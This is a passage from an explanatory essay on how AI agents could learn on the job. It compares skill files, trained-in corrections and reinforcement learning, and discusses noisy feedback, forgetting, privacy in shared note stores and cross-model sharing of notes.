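| Skill file | The same, with corrections over time | Until somebody changes or deletes it | Other copies, and often other models |
| Corrections trained into the weights | Explanations of many mistakes | Until later training disturbs it | Copies of the same model |
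| RL on results | A correct label for each practice slide | Until later training disturbs it | Copies of the same model |

A skill file looks like the best first choice because it can hold labelled pictures as well as text. Written rules alone might not be enough, because the biologist may not be able to explain how she recognises a macrophage, whereas a bank can state a new approval rule in one sentence. None of the experiments above involved judging images, so it is unclear how many pictures she would need.

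RL suits the slides better than it suits customer service. Looking at a slide doesn't change it, so the model can try the same slide 16 times and one label from the biologist can grade all 16 answers. But there are only two possible answers, so if half the dots are macrophages, a guess is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever poor reasoning accompanied the correct guesses.

She also has to find out whether the model has learned. Suppose she holds back 20 slides to test it, and it gets 18 right. Its true accuracy could be from about 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). She would need to label many more slides to narrow that range, and if the task only lasts an afternoon, testing the model could take longer than doing the task.

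### Wrong feedback, forgetting and private data

The feedback in Tablan and colleagues' experiment was always right. Customers sometimes accept bad advice, and they complain about correct decisions. If a pass/fail verdict is wrong at random with probability e, the average difference in reward between a good and a bad attempt shrinks from 1 to

1 − 2e

If 20% of verdicts are wrong, the difference is 0.6. At pass rates near 50%, the model then needs about 2.8 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.6²) to get an equally clear signal.

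More attempts don't help if the grader makes the same error every time. In one database task from Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, the model had to report the number of loans in each of two categories. The task didn't specify an order, but the grader required the larger number first. Four versions of the model made 64 attempts in total, and all failed. The four attempts described in the paper failed because of the row order. A model that learns from such a grader learns to use an order that the user never asked for.

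*Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies when a small model improves from user feedback and when it gets worse. It cites findings that training towards a stand-in for the real goal eventually worsens performance on the real goal, and that repeatedly training a model on its own output can degrade it.

Each method also forgets in its own way:

- A full input has to drop or compress something. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compression lost 60% of the facts.
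- A growing store of notes can return the wrong one of two similar rules, or keep a rule after the policy has changed.
- New training can damage old skills. *Learning through Discernment* cites evidence that training a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, causes less forgetting than changing all the weights, but also less learning.

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained adapters, which a firm could remove to restore the original model. Their main score doesn't measure whether the model lost skills unrelated to its current setting.

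Privacy limits how much the copies can share. The store that Tablan and colleagues used makes each lesson available to every connected agent unless the operator sets up domains with separate access rules. A bank would need such rules to stop a note about one customer from reaching an agent that serves another. The bank can at least find and delete a note, but to remove a customer's influence from the model's weights, it might have to go back to an earlier version and repeat the later training. The experiment used simulated customers, so it didn't measure how often real details would leak.

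Sharing notes can also work between different models. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude gained 6.6 points from Mistral's. Both were tested on the tasks the notes came from. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one model's notes made another model worse, because they contained habits that suited only the model that wrote them.

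### Can training make a model better at learning on the job?

Training in environments may help teach a model to learn on the job, although Patel poses the dilemma as a choice between pre-built skills and learning on the job.

Luo and colleagues trained models to use skill files. A stronger model first supplied examples, because reinforcement learning alone produced too weak a signal. Training with GRPO then rewarded only correct answers, and the model learned to describe the skill it needed, retrieve a file and apply it. Average performance on five benchmarks rose by 66.59% over the base model for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 34.82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of the gain may come from learning the required format, but using written instructions well would help in almost any workplace, and a developer only has to teach that skill once.

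Combining GRPO with earlier records supports the same conclusion. The combination beat the best version with records alone by only 2.2 points, which is small given the variation between runs. But it raised the average with all four ways of choosing records, and it changed how the model worked. On the database, the model went back to running queries before it submitted an answer. In the simulated apps, it inspected the result of its last change more often, while still skipping the documentation it no longer needed. RL seems to have taught the model which checks it could skip.

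But that training took place in the same setting as the test. The maths practice described earlier, which made a model better at using feedback on code, is closer to what a developer would want from broad training. The Witness results suggest a limit, since any advantage Opus 5 had gained from similar games seems to have disappeared when the rules combined in an unfamiliar way. None of these experiments varied the number of training environments and then measured how quickly the model learned at a new workplace.

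What agents learn on the job could also be used in the next round of training. Patel describes Millidge's suggestion that agents might do different jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model that trains on it in batches. Lessons that thousands of firms had discovered separately could then go into the weights, while the macrophage pictures stayed in one laboratory's skill file. The firms would have to agree to share their lessons, and somebody would have to filter out the wrong ones before every copy of the model learned them.
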